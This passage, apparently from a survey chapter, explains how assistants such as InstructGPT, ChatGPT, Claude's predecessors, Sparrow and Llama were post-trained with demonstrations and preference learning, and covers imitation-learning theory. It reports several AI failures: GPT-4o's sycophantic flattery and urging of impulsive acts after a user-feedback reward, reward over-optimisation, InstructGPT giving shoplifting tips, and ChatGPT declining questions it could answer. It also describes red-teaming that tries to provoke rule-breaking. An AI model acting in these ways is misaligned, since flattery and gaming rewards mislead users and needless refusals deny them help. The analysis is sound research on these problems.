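The policy started from a separate supervised model, not the 16-epoch one, trained for two epochs on demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. During reinforcement learning, another network, the value function, estimated the expected score so that PPO could make better-than-expected answers more probable. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight per prompt. The KL penalty used a $\beta$ of 0.02, and labellers gave poor ratings to policies with no penalty and to those with a penalty 100 times as strong.

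The policy that came out of this procedure was worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worry that it would encourage developers to use less well-behaved models. Their remedy was to continue pretraining during reinforcement learning, by adding this term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

$$\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

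The new term rewards the policy for giving high probability to passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training text. The term's weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining passages for every episode. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained this way.

The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' results when the prompt included worked examples. DROP and SQuADv2 test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the last row shows scores for translation from French to English. Higher scores are better.

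| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning caused the largest losses, and adding pretraining text recovered most of them. Supervised training on demonstrations also lowered scores, especially when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after supervised training and was still only 15.2 in the final model.

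A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its usual value, with plain GPT-3 as the reference policy. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers everything else the model learned. They caution that mixing in pretraining text may also bring back undesirable behaviour found in that text.

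### What labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues tested models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, the supervised model, and finally the model that had also learned from comparisons, with a significant improvement at each step. To find the helpful prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that made GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used the reward model to choose the best one.

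Ouyang and colleagues plotted the win rates for each size without printing the numbers, but they did print these for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the helpful prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |
| Supervised model | 73% |

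The 73% measures the gain from the preference stage over the supervised baseline. The gain from demonstrations is harder to determine. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about as often as they preferred it to prompted GPT-3 (71%). On a Bradley–Terry scale, that would make the supervised model no better than GPT-3 with a good prompt. But when labellers compared those two directly, they preferred the supervised model. Preferences among several models need not fit a single scale, and the 71% has a margin of error of 4 points, so these numbers don't establish how much the demonstrations added.

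The best-known result is that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the helpful prompt. The small model still scored lower on benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, with 55.9 on HellaSwag against the large GPT-3's 79.1, and 27.7 on translation against 39.9. Labellers were judging whether an answer did what the customer had asked, so a large model that ignored the request got little credit for its greater capability.

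The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its predecessors. So Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change much, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

Labellers' overall preferences conceal some differences between the stages. OpenAI gave scores for all three kinds of model when it announced InstructGPT.

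| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

The first row covers requests such as summaries, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The supervised model invented facts least often, and the rate more than doubled after the preference stage, even though labellers preferred the resulting answers overall. One possible reason is that the supervised model had learned from very short answers, which leave less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues published no correction for answer length like the one in the summarisation work, so length may also explain part of the 73% preference.

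TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a misconception. The whole improvement on this benchmark came with the preference stage. An automatic scorer gave InstructGPT an even higher score, 0.689, for answers both true and informative, but the researchers acknowledge that automatic scoring overstated the gains. In human evaluations, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

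Nearly all of the reduction in toxicity came with the demonstrations. It also depended on an instruction to be polite and respectful; without that instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3, scoring 0.400 against 0.285, because it was better at following instructions. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social stereotypes.

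Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from what its labellers rewarded. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it gave several possible outcomes and a disclaimer that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also gave tips for shoplifting when asked. The researchers attribute this to putting helpfulness first during training.

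### What the comparison of stages leaves open

No model in the InstructGPT experiments went straight from pretraining to the preference stage. The researchers tried one and two epochs of supervised training on demonstrations, with different amounts of pretraining text, and the choice did not affect the final results much. The reward model worked about as well without the demonstrations, and in the benchmark tests GPT-3 could replace the supervised model as the reference for the KL penalty. The supervised model's remaining uses were to supply answers worth comparing and to serve as the policy's starting point. GPT-3 with a good prompt might have done both, but nobody tested this.

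The experiments also gave the comparison stage more resources than the demonstration stage. Labellers ranked answers to 2.6 times as many prompts as they wrote answers for, and each ranking covered at least four answers. Training the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while the largest InstructGPT took 60. No experiment used the extra resources to give a supervised model more or better demonstrations.

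The prompts also differed. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration data, while customers wrote 80% of those in the comparison data and all of those used for reinforcement learning. The test prompts also came from customers, so the preference stage gave the model far more practice on the kind of request that appeared in the test. Some of that stage's apparent advantage may come from the prompts rather than the comparisons. Collecting demonstrations for the same customer prompts would have separated the two explanations.

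Most of the final ratings came from the contract labellers who had supplied the training data, so a model could have scored well by learning their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by hiring other labellers, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. These checks make it unlikely that the results reflect a few people's quirks. But the new labellers came from the same companies, so the checks are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

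### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves, rather than to "human values" in general. The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

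The researchers influenced the labellers' choices by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases. Customers also influenced the training, because their prompts determined which tasks the model was trained on. Customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products, for instance if a company wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform. The customers were also not representative of the public, since most had come through a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

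Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that any of these groups is "the right source of preferences". To save money, they had only one labeller judge most comparisons, which hid the cases where labellers would have disagreed. They argue that even with more labels, the average choice may be the wrong target. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, the judgements of labellers from that group might deserve more weight. They consider it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences, and suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include, and a model adapted to one group could affect people outside it.

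## What developers' documents show about deployed assistants

The models that OpenAI's customers used in 2022 differed from those that Ouyang and colleagues tested in the InstructGPT paper. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the deployed versions on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". It described that method only in the autumn, in a model index for researchers. The index entries show that OpenAI was selling an instruction-following assistant before it had used the full recipe in its main commercial models.

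### The models behind OpenAI's API

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), which tested these models, preserve the index's entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the InstructGPT models on its API, with FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy"). FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. Only the later text-davinci-003 was trained by reinforcement learning, using PPO and reward models trained on comparisons.

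FeedME uses human ratings, as the comparison stage does, but trains by imitation, as the demonstration stage does. People rate the model's answers, and the ratings only determine which answers the next model imitates. Answers rated 6 are left out of training just as answers rated 1 are, so training doesn't teach the model what makes an answer bad. There is also no reward model for the policy to exploit.

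Comparisons may still have influenced these models indirectly. According to a commenter on the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Jan Leike said the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from pretrained ones. If some of those earlier models had been through reinforcement learning, FeedME would have trained the newer ones to imitate their answers.

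Outsiders had generally assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. That post's writer had spent months discussing the model's odd habits with dozens of people as effects of RLHF, and nobody had objected. Another post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deception. A commenter there argues that OpenAI told no explicit lie but did little as an organisation to correct the mistake. Either way, experienced users could not tell from a model's behaviour which training stages had produced it.

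text-davinci-002 differs from the original GPT-3 in more than its fine-tuning, because it descends from code-davinci-002, a model trained on billions of lines of source code as well as text. This complicates the experiment that a commenter on the first post proposed, which treats GPT-3 as the case without fine-tuning, text-davinci-002 as imitation and text-davinci-003 as the full recipe.

The step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 is a closer match. *SALMON* (2023), a paper on training reward models to follow written principles, reports that the later model writes better, handles complex instructions better and produces longer output. PPO may have caused all of these changes, but new or additional data could have too, and the index entries give no quantities.

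The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence from released products. A developer trains one model, adds whatever seems to help, and releases it. This shows that the recipe can produce a useful assistant and that a company thought it worth the cost. But without a second model trained the same way except for one missing stage, readers can't tell what that stage contributed.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT in November as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but on conversations. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year.

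For the demonstrations, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions while composing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT demonstrations, which it had converted into dialogue. For the comparisons, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fitted reward models and optimised the policy with PPO, and repeated this process several times.

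In the announcement, OpenAI gives its assessment of what each stage did badly, but it does not report the number of conversations, rankings or trainers, the model's size, or any comparison with a version that had only the demonstration stage.

OpenAI attributes ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to reward over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues had measured a similar effect of length in summaries two years earlier. On false statements, OpenAI writes that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. It adds that demonstrations contribute to the problem because they reflect what the trainer knows, even though the best answer depends on what the model knows. For example, if a trainer writes down the date of an obscure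 battle, a model that doesn't know the date learns to produce one anyway. These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI presents no experiments to support them.

### Anthropic's start from a prompt

Anthropic produced a similar kind of assistant without commissioning thousands of written answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning. When these conversations are placed before a user's question, a pretrained model tends to continue in the same manner. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

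A prompt that long takes up a large part of the model's context window, which held 8,192 tokens. Askell and colleagues therefore trained the model to behave as though the prompt were there, a procedure they call context distillation. It lowers this loss:

$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\;\|\;p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is the text that follows it. The original model, $p_0$, receives the prompt, but the model in training, $p_\theta$, does not. The loss is zero when the two give the same probabilities.

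Distillation is still imitation, but its target carries more information than a written answer. Suppose the prompted model would answer a vague question directly 60% of the time and ask for clarification 40% of the time. A written demonstration shows only one of these choices, whereas distillation trains the model towards both probabilities. It also trains the model towards the prompted model's probabilities for every token that follows.

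According to Askell and colleagues, distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations. They suggest that a prompt indicates the kind of text the model should predict, whereas fine-tuning on so little data changes its predictions about text in general. Small models got worse at other tasks when given the prompt, but large ones hardly did. The researchers also expected prompting to add little beyond a mixture of what was already in the training data. For example, a model might imitate an honest-sounding assistant and still falsely imply that it can book a flight.

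Askell and colleagues also compared imitation with learning from preferences on a range of existing datasets. The preference-trained models did much better where the data had many levels of quality, as with summaries, and their lead often grew with model size. There was little difference where an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. A likely reason is that a model can learn most of a pass-or-fail standard from right answers alone, whereas good summaries alone don't show what separates them from mediocre ones. However, the study measured accuracy, which for summaries meant picking the better of two. That is a reward model's job, and the result doesn't directly show that a policy trained on that reward will write better summaries.

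Comparisons cost money, so the team first trained the preference models on free public data that already contains judgements, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. This helped most when few purpose-made comparisons were available. Large models improved significantly in tests with 500 and 5,000 pairs.

### Weekly comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues added the preference stage the following spring in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and saw two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the better reply, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the worse one.

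The comparisons came in three batches. The first used the initial models, and the second used replies that an early preference model had selected from several attempts. For the third, the team retrained the preference model and the policy about once a week and gave the crowdworkers the new policy. The same kind of repeated labelling had helped in the Atari games and the 2019 summarisation work. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly higher. Because later models also had more data, Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with the amount of data held fixed, and report that it strengthened their conclusion.

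They also tested for over-optimisation without a "gold" model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues later used for their curves.

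Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of comparison solved most of this problem for large models. Bai and colleagues think the way they collected harmlessness data still caused problems. Workers always picked the worse reply, so those conversations became steadily more harmful, and the data contained few examples of handling a hostile request well. Written demonstrations could have supplied such examples.

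Bai and colleagues write that OpenAI included a supervised stage in training InstructGPT, while their own fine-tuning "occurs purely through RL". They also used context distillation, but they consider it much closer to prompting. They believe the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, fitting a preference model and running reinforcement learning.

That claim depends partly on what counts as a demonstration. People wrote the 14 conversations to show how an assistant should behave, so the conversations are demonstrations, and the policy learned to imitate a model that had seen them. Anthropic removed the large set of commissioned answers, of which OpenAI had used about 13,000. The work is good evidence that developers can train an assistant without such a set, but much weaker evidence that they can train one without any imitation.

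Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, a figure Bai and colleagues advise reading with caution. On standard benchmarks, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters also did better than their pretrained versions when the prompt had no worked examples, and equally well when it did. Smaller models did much worse than their pretrained versions. InstructGPT's benchmark performance had fallen at 175 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference. The lack of a long supervised stage in Bai and colleagues' training might be part of the reason, but the two companies also used different pretrained models, data and tests.

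### Sparrow and comparisons made by AI

DeepMind's Sparrow also began with a prompt, which made Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, behave like a dialogue assistant. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human. Participants either chose the best of several replies or tried to make the system break one rule and then judged whether it had. The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgement and used both in reinforcement learning. When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Asking about one rule at a time gives the developer more control over what the labels mean than asking which reply is better overall. The 2019 summarisation labellers, who were asked the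 broader question, had not judged summaries as the researchers intended.

Anthropic then replaced some of the human judges with a model that applied written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers in light of a principle and rewrite them. They fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and had it produce pairs of new answers. Another model picked the less harmful answer in each pair according to the principles. The researchers trained the preference model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

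This procedure restored a supervised stage, in which the model wrote its own demonstrations. The researchers' reason was similar to the one in the Atari work. If the model's answers start closer to the wanted behaviour, reinforcement learning has less to discover. People still decided what counted as harmless, but by writing a short list of principles rather than labelling thousands of pairs. If the judging model misinterprets a principle, it will do so consistently, with no second labeller to disagree.

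### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta published far more about its recipe than OpenAI had about ChatGPT's. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. The team had found that a modest number of carefully written answers worked better than millions of examples from public instruction datasets, and that samples from the fine-tuned model were often as good as the written answers. Because further demonstrations taught the model little, Meta shifted its spending to comparisons and collected more than a million.

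The paper also argues that annotators differ a lot in how well they write but agree more when judging answers. A model trained on their writing learns to imitate the poor answers too. A model can also write better than any of its annotators, but they can still tell which of two answers is better. Many on the team had initially favoured demonstrations because they provide a denser signal, and had thought reinforcement learning was unstable.

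This is the clearest explanation a large developer has given for putting most of its effort into the preference stage. It is a reason to limit the number of demonstrations, but the model still needed some, since its samples became competitive only after fine-tuning. Meta also did not publish a model trained on the extra demonstrations it could have bought with the money it spent on preference data.

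Llama 2's preference stage had five rounds. In the first four, the developers used best-of-$n$ selection, which had worked well for WebGPT, and then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. This resembles FeedME, but with a reward model selecting the answers instead of labellers who gave them a 7. The developers added PPO only in the fifth round. Most of the preference stage therefore trained the model by imitation, with human comparisons determining which answers it imitated.

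In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) report that they dropped PPO. Llama 3 went through six rounds, each with new comparisons and new fine-tuning data. In each round, the reward model selected the best of several answers, and the developers fine-tuned Llama 3 on the selected answers and other data. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a reward model. They report that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Annotators could also edit the better of two answers, which produced both a comparison and a kind of demonstration.

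The developers used models to generate much of the fine-tuning data for code, then checked the code by running it. They were thus using automatic checks to filter supervised training data before such checks became common as rewards.

### Recipes published in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains a rare description of how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", and then runs reinforcement learning with several rewards. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave, and whether users like it. The order is the same as in 2022, but models can now also write the demonstrations, and there are more kinds of reward.

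Developers who release their models' weights give more detail. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025) in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards. Other models wrote most of the demonstrations, and human judges played almost no part in the comparisons. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's answer would be better. Ibarz and colleagues had made a similar assumption when they labelled comparisons automatically.

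Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on answers that came largely from the company's earlier and specialised models. People or models filtered these answers for quality. In the reinforcement learning that followed, programs checked the model's answers to tasks with definite solutions. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers using written criteria, whereas people made the comparisons for InstructGPT.

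*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes general training that still uses human comparisons as one source of reward, alongside rules and model judgements. Like Moonshot, Zhipu begins with supervised fine-tuning. It also trains separate expert models for areas such as reasoning and tool use, then trains the final model on their answers.

DeepSeek did something similar for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Specialist models trained by reinforcement learning produced data for the main model. One stage of reinforcement learning then covered reasoning, tool use and general helpfulness. Reasoning tasks had rewards computed by rules, while for general requests a model scored each answer against criteria written for that prompt. The company's earlier DeepSeek-R1 did much to popularize verifiable rewards.

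The table sets these recipes next to the earlier ones.

| Model | Start | How preferences enter | Further stages or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | Human demonstrations and top-rated model answers | Ratings, as a filter | None disclosed |
| ChatGPT (2022) | Trainers' conversations, with model suggestions | Human rankings, PPO | Several rounds |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Distilled prompt of 14 conversations | Human comparisons, reinforcement learning | Weekly updates |
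| Sparrow (2022) | Prompted model | Human comparisons, reinforcement learning | Reward for keeping 23 rules |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 demonstrations | Human comparisons, selection of best answers, then PPO | Five rounds |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Selected model answers and other data | Human comparisons, DPO | Six rounds |
| ChatGPT's GPT-4o (2025) | Answers by people or models | User feedback among several rewards | Rewards for correctness and safety |
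| Olmo 3, reasoning version (2025) | Mostly model-written answers | Pairs from a large and a small model, DPO | Verifiable rewards |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Mostly model-written answers | The model's own comparisons | Verifiable rewards, in the same stage |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Model-written answers, partly from experts | Human and AI judgements | Verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Answers from specialist models | AI scores against written criteria | Verifiable rewards, in the same stage |

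Every model in the table learned to imitate examples, or at least began with a prompt, before any reinforcement learning. The developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this recipe than if each had arrived at it independently.

The bigger change is in where the demonstrations come from. InstructGPT's came from labellers. Several of the 2025 recipes use the same training loss, but their demonstrations come from another model, which had usually been through a preference stage of its own. A developer who fine-tunes on that model's answers and skips comparisons still benefits from the comparisons used to train it. It is therefore hard to find a recent assistant whose training did not depend on comparisons, either directly or through another model.

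Smaller teams do the same. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of training on one or a few graphics cards, describes a web agent that learned first from recorded actions of Anthropic's Claude, then through DPO, and then through reinforcement learning in a live browser. The recipe has also spread beyond text. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a video generator on curated examples, then optimises it against four reward models that score video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion and match to the prompt.

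### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

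The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is a weaker signal than a comparison because the user judges one answer without seeing another. OpenAI considers it often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post announcing the rollback, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

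Each of the changes had looked beneficial when tested individually. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With one new signal weighted at 20% and the main reward at 80%, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With both new signals at 20% and the main reward at 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward flattery, though neither signal would have caused this alone.

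The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it partly measured whether users approved of the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to earn their approval. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 evaluation of their summaries had the same weakness. The testers who objected in 2025 applied a different standard. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let such concerns block a release even when the user trial looks good.

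Like most deployment records, the episode does not isolate the effect of a preference signal. The update also changed how the model used fresh information and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for a version without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

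## Theory: what each stage can and cannot contribute

Developers rarely publish a second model that lacks only one stage, so some researchers have studied the two kinds of training mathematically. Their theorems separate effects that are combined in a released model. But each theorem depends on assumptions, and several of these assumptions don't hold for language models.

### How small errors compound

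A policy trained by imitation learns from situations that the demonstrator reached. When it acts alone, its own earlier moves decide which situation comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can therefore compound over a long task. Suppose that, in the demonstrator's situations, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$, and that any step costs between 0 and 1. Over a task of $T$ steps, the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

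$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. Doubling the length of the task can quadruple the extra cost. The square appears because an error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can then spoil all the steps that remain. A car that drifts off the road, for example, meets views that no careful driver ever recorded.

As an illustration, suppose a policy must write 0 and 1 alternately. It has learned to write the opposite of the previous symbol, and it does so correctly 99% of the time. After one slip, every symbol is wrong for its position until a second slip restores the pattern. The expected number of wrong symbols is

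$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take from earlier work on sequence prediction. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives about 0.5 wrong symbols in a sequence of 10 and 29 in a sequence of 100. If errors did not compound, the numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

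Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects demonstrations in the situations the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, the expert says what to do in each of those situations, and the learner is trained again on the old and new data together. If a wrong move adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost grows only as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now measured in the learner's situations. $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps.

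For a language model, this would mean asking people to continue the model's half-finished answers, including the bad ones. InstructGPT's labellers instead wrote their demonstrations from scratch. The preference stage does train the model on its own text, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the value of reinforcement learning for text, because a language model normally can't take back a token.

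### Conditions under which errors compound less

Fourteen years after Ross and Bagnell, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth. They studied training with the logarithmic loss, which is the imitation loss of the demonstration stage. Suppose that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, that the total reward for the task lies between 0 and $R$, and that the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

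$$\text{shortfall in reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task does not appear.

The proof uses the chance that the learner and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in the task. Until their first disagreement they are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. The proof therefore avoids the step that introduces the extra factor of $T$ in the older argument. The imitation loss suits this proof because the token losses sum to the negative log probability of the whole answer. Minimising it therefore fits the probabilities of whole answers, and standard maximum-likelihood results bound the remaining error in terms of $n$ alone.

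The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many demonstrations are needed to make disagreement rare. A policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will still write 29 wrong symbols out of 100. But if the same rule applies at every position, a longer demonstration also shows the rule more often.

The table gives the worst-case growth in the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed shortfall as the task gets longer.

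| Demonstrator and learner | Total reward has a fixed range | Each step has its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent demonstrator, one network for all steps | No growth | Proportional to length |
| Consistent demonstrator, separate policy for each step | Proportional to length | Square of length |
| Variable demonstrator, one network for all steps | No growth | Square of length |

Language models meet some of these conditions. Developers use the logarithmic loss, the same network produces every token, and a judge usually gives one verdict on the whole answer. But the demonstrators are not consistent, since two labellers will write different answers to the same prompt. With inconsistent demonstrators, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it would take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

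The assumption that the learner's set of policies includes the demonstrator's is harder to defend, because human writers are not neural networks with the learner's architecture. Foster and colleagues guaranteed it in their experiments by using neural networks as demonstrators and giving the learner the same architecture. The shortfall then didn't grow with length in a walking task or in the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex policy.

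Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens when this assumption fails. They measured error with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They constructed cases in which the best available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the demonstrator, but next-token prediction picks a model whose distance is at least of the order of $\varepsilon^2 T$, until it reaches a constant. Training on more demonstrations doesn't help, because the wrong model has the lower loss. They also proved that no loss built up token by token can avoid this growth in the worst case. Another method can, but it is impractical to compute.

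One of their examples of such a mismatch is a weak model trained on the output of a much stronger one, and recent recipes often get their demonstrations this way. Another example is a demonstrator who uses information that the learner lacks. OpenAI has complained about trainers writing down facts the model doesn't know, which looks like the same problem.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much errors compound in a particular assistant. Errors also need many steps to compound. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrations were very short, whereas an agent that browses the web for an hour may take thousands of steps.

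### Why likelihood ignores how bad an error is

At each step, the imitation loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. Suppose a labeller writes "Never mix bleach with ammonia". One model gives "Never" a probability of 0.7 and "Always" 0.3. Another is certain of "Never" but gives "mix" a probability of 0.7 and "combine" 0.3. If each model is certain of every other token in the sentence, both have a loss of $-\log 0.7$, or about 0.36, although the first gives dangerous advice three times in ten.

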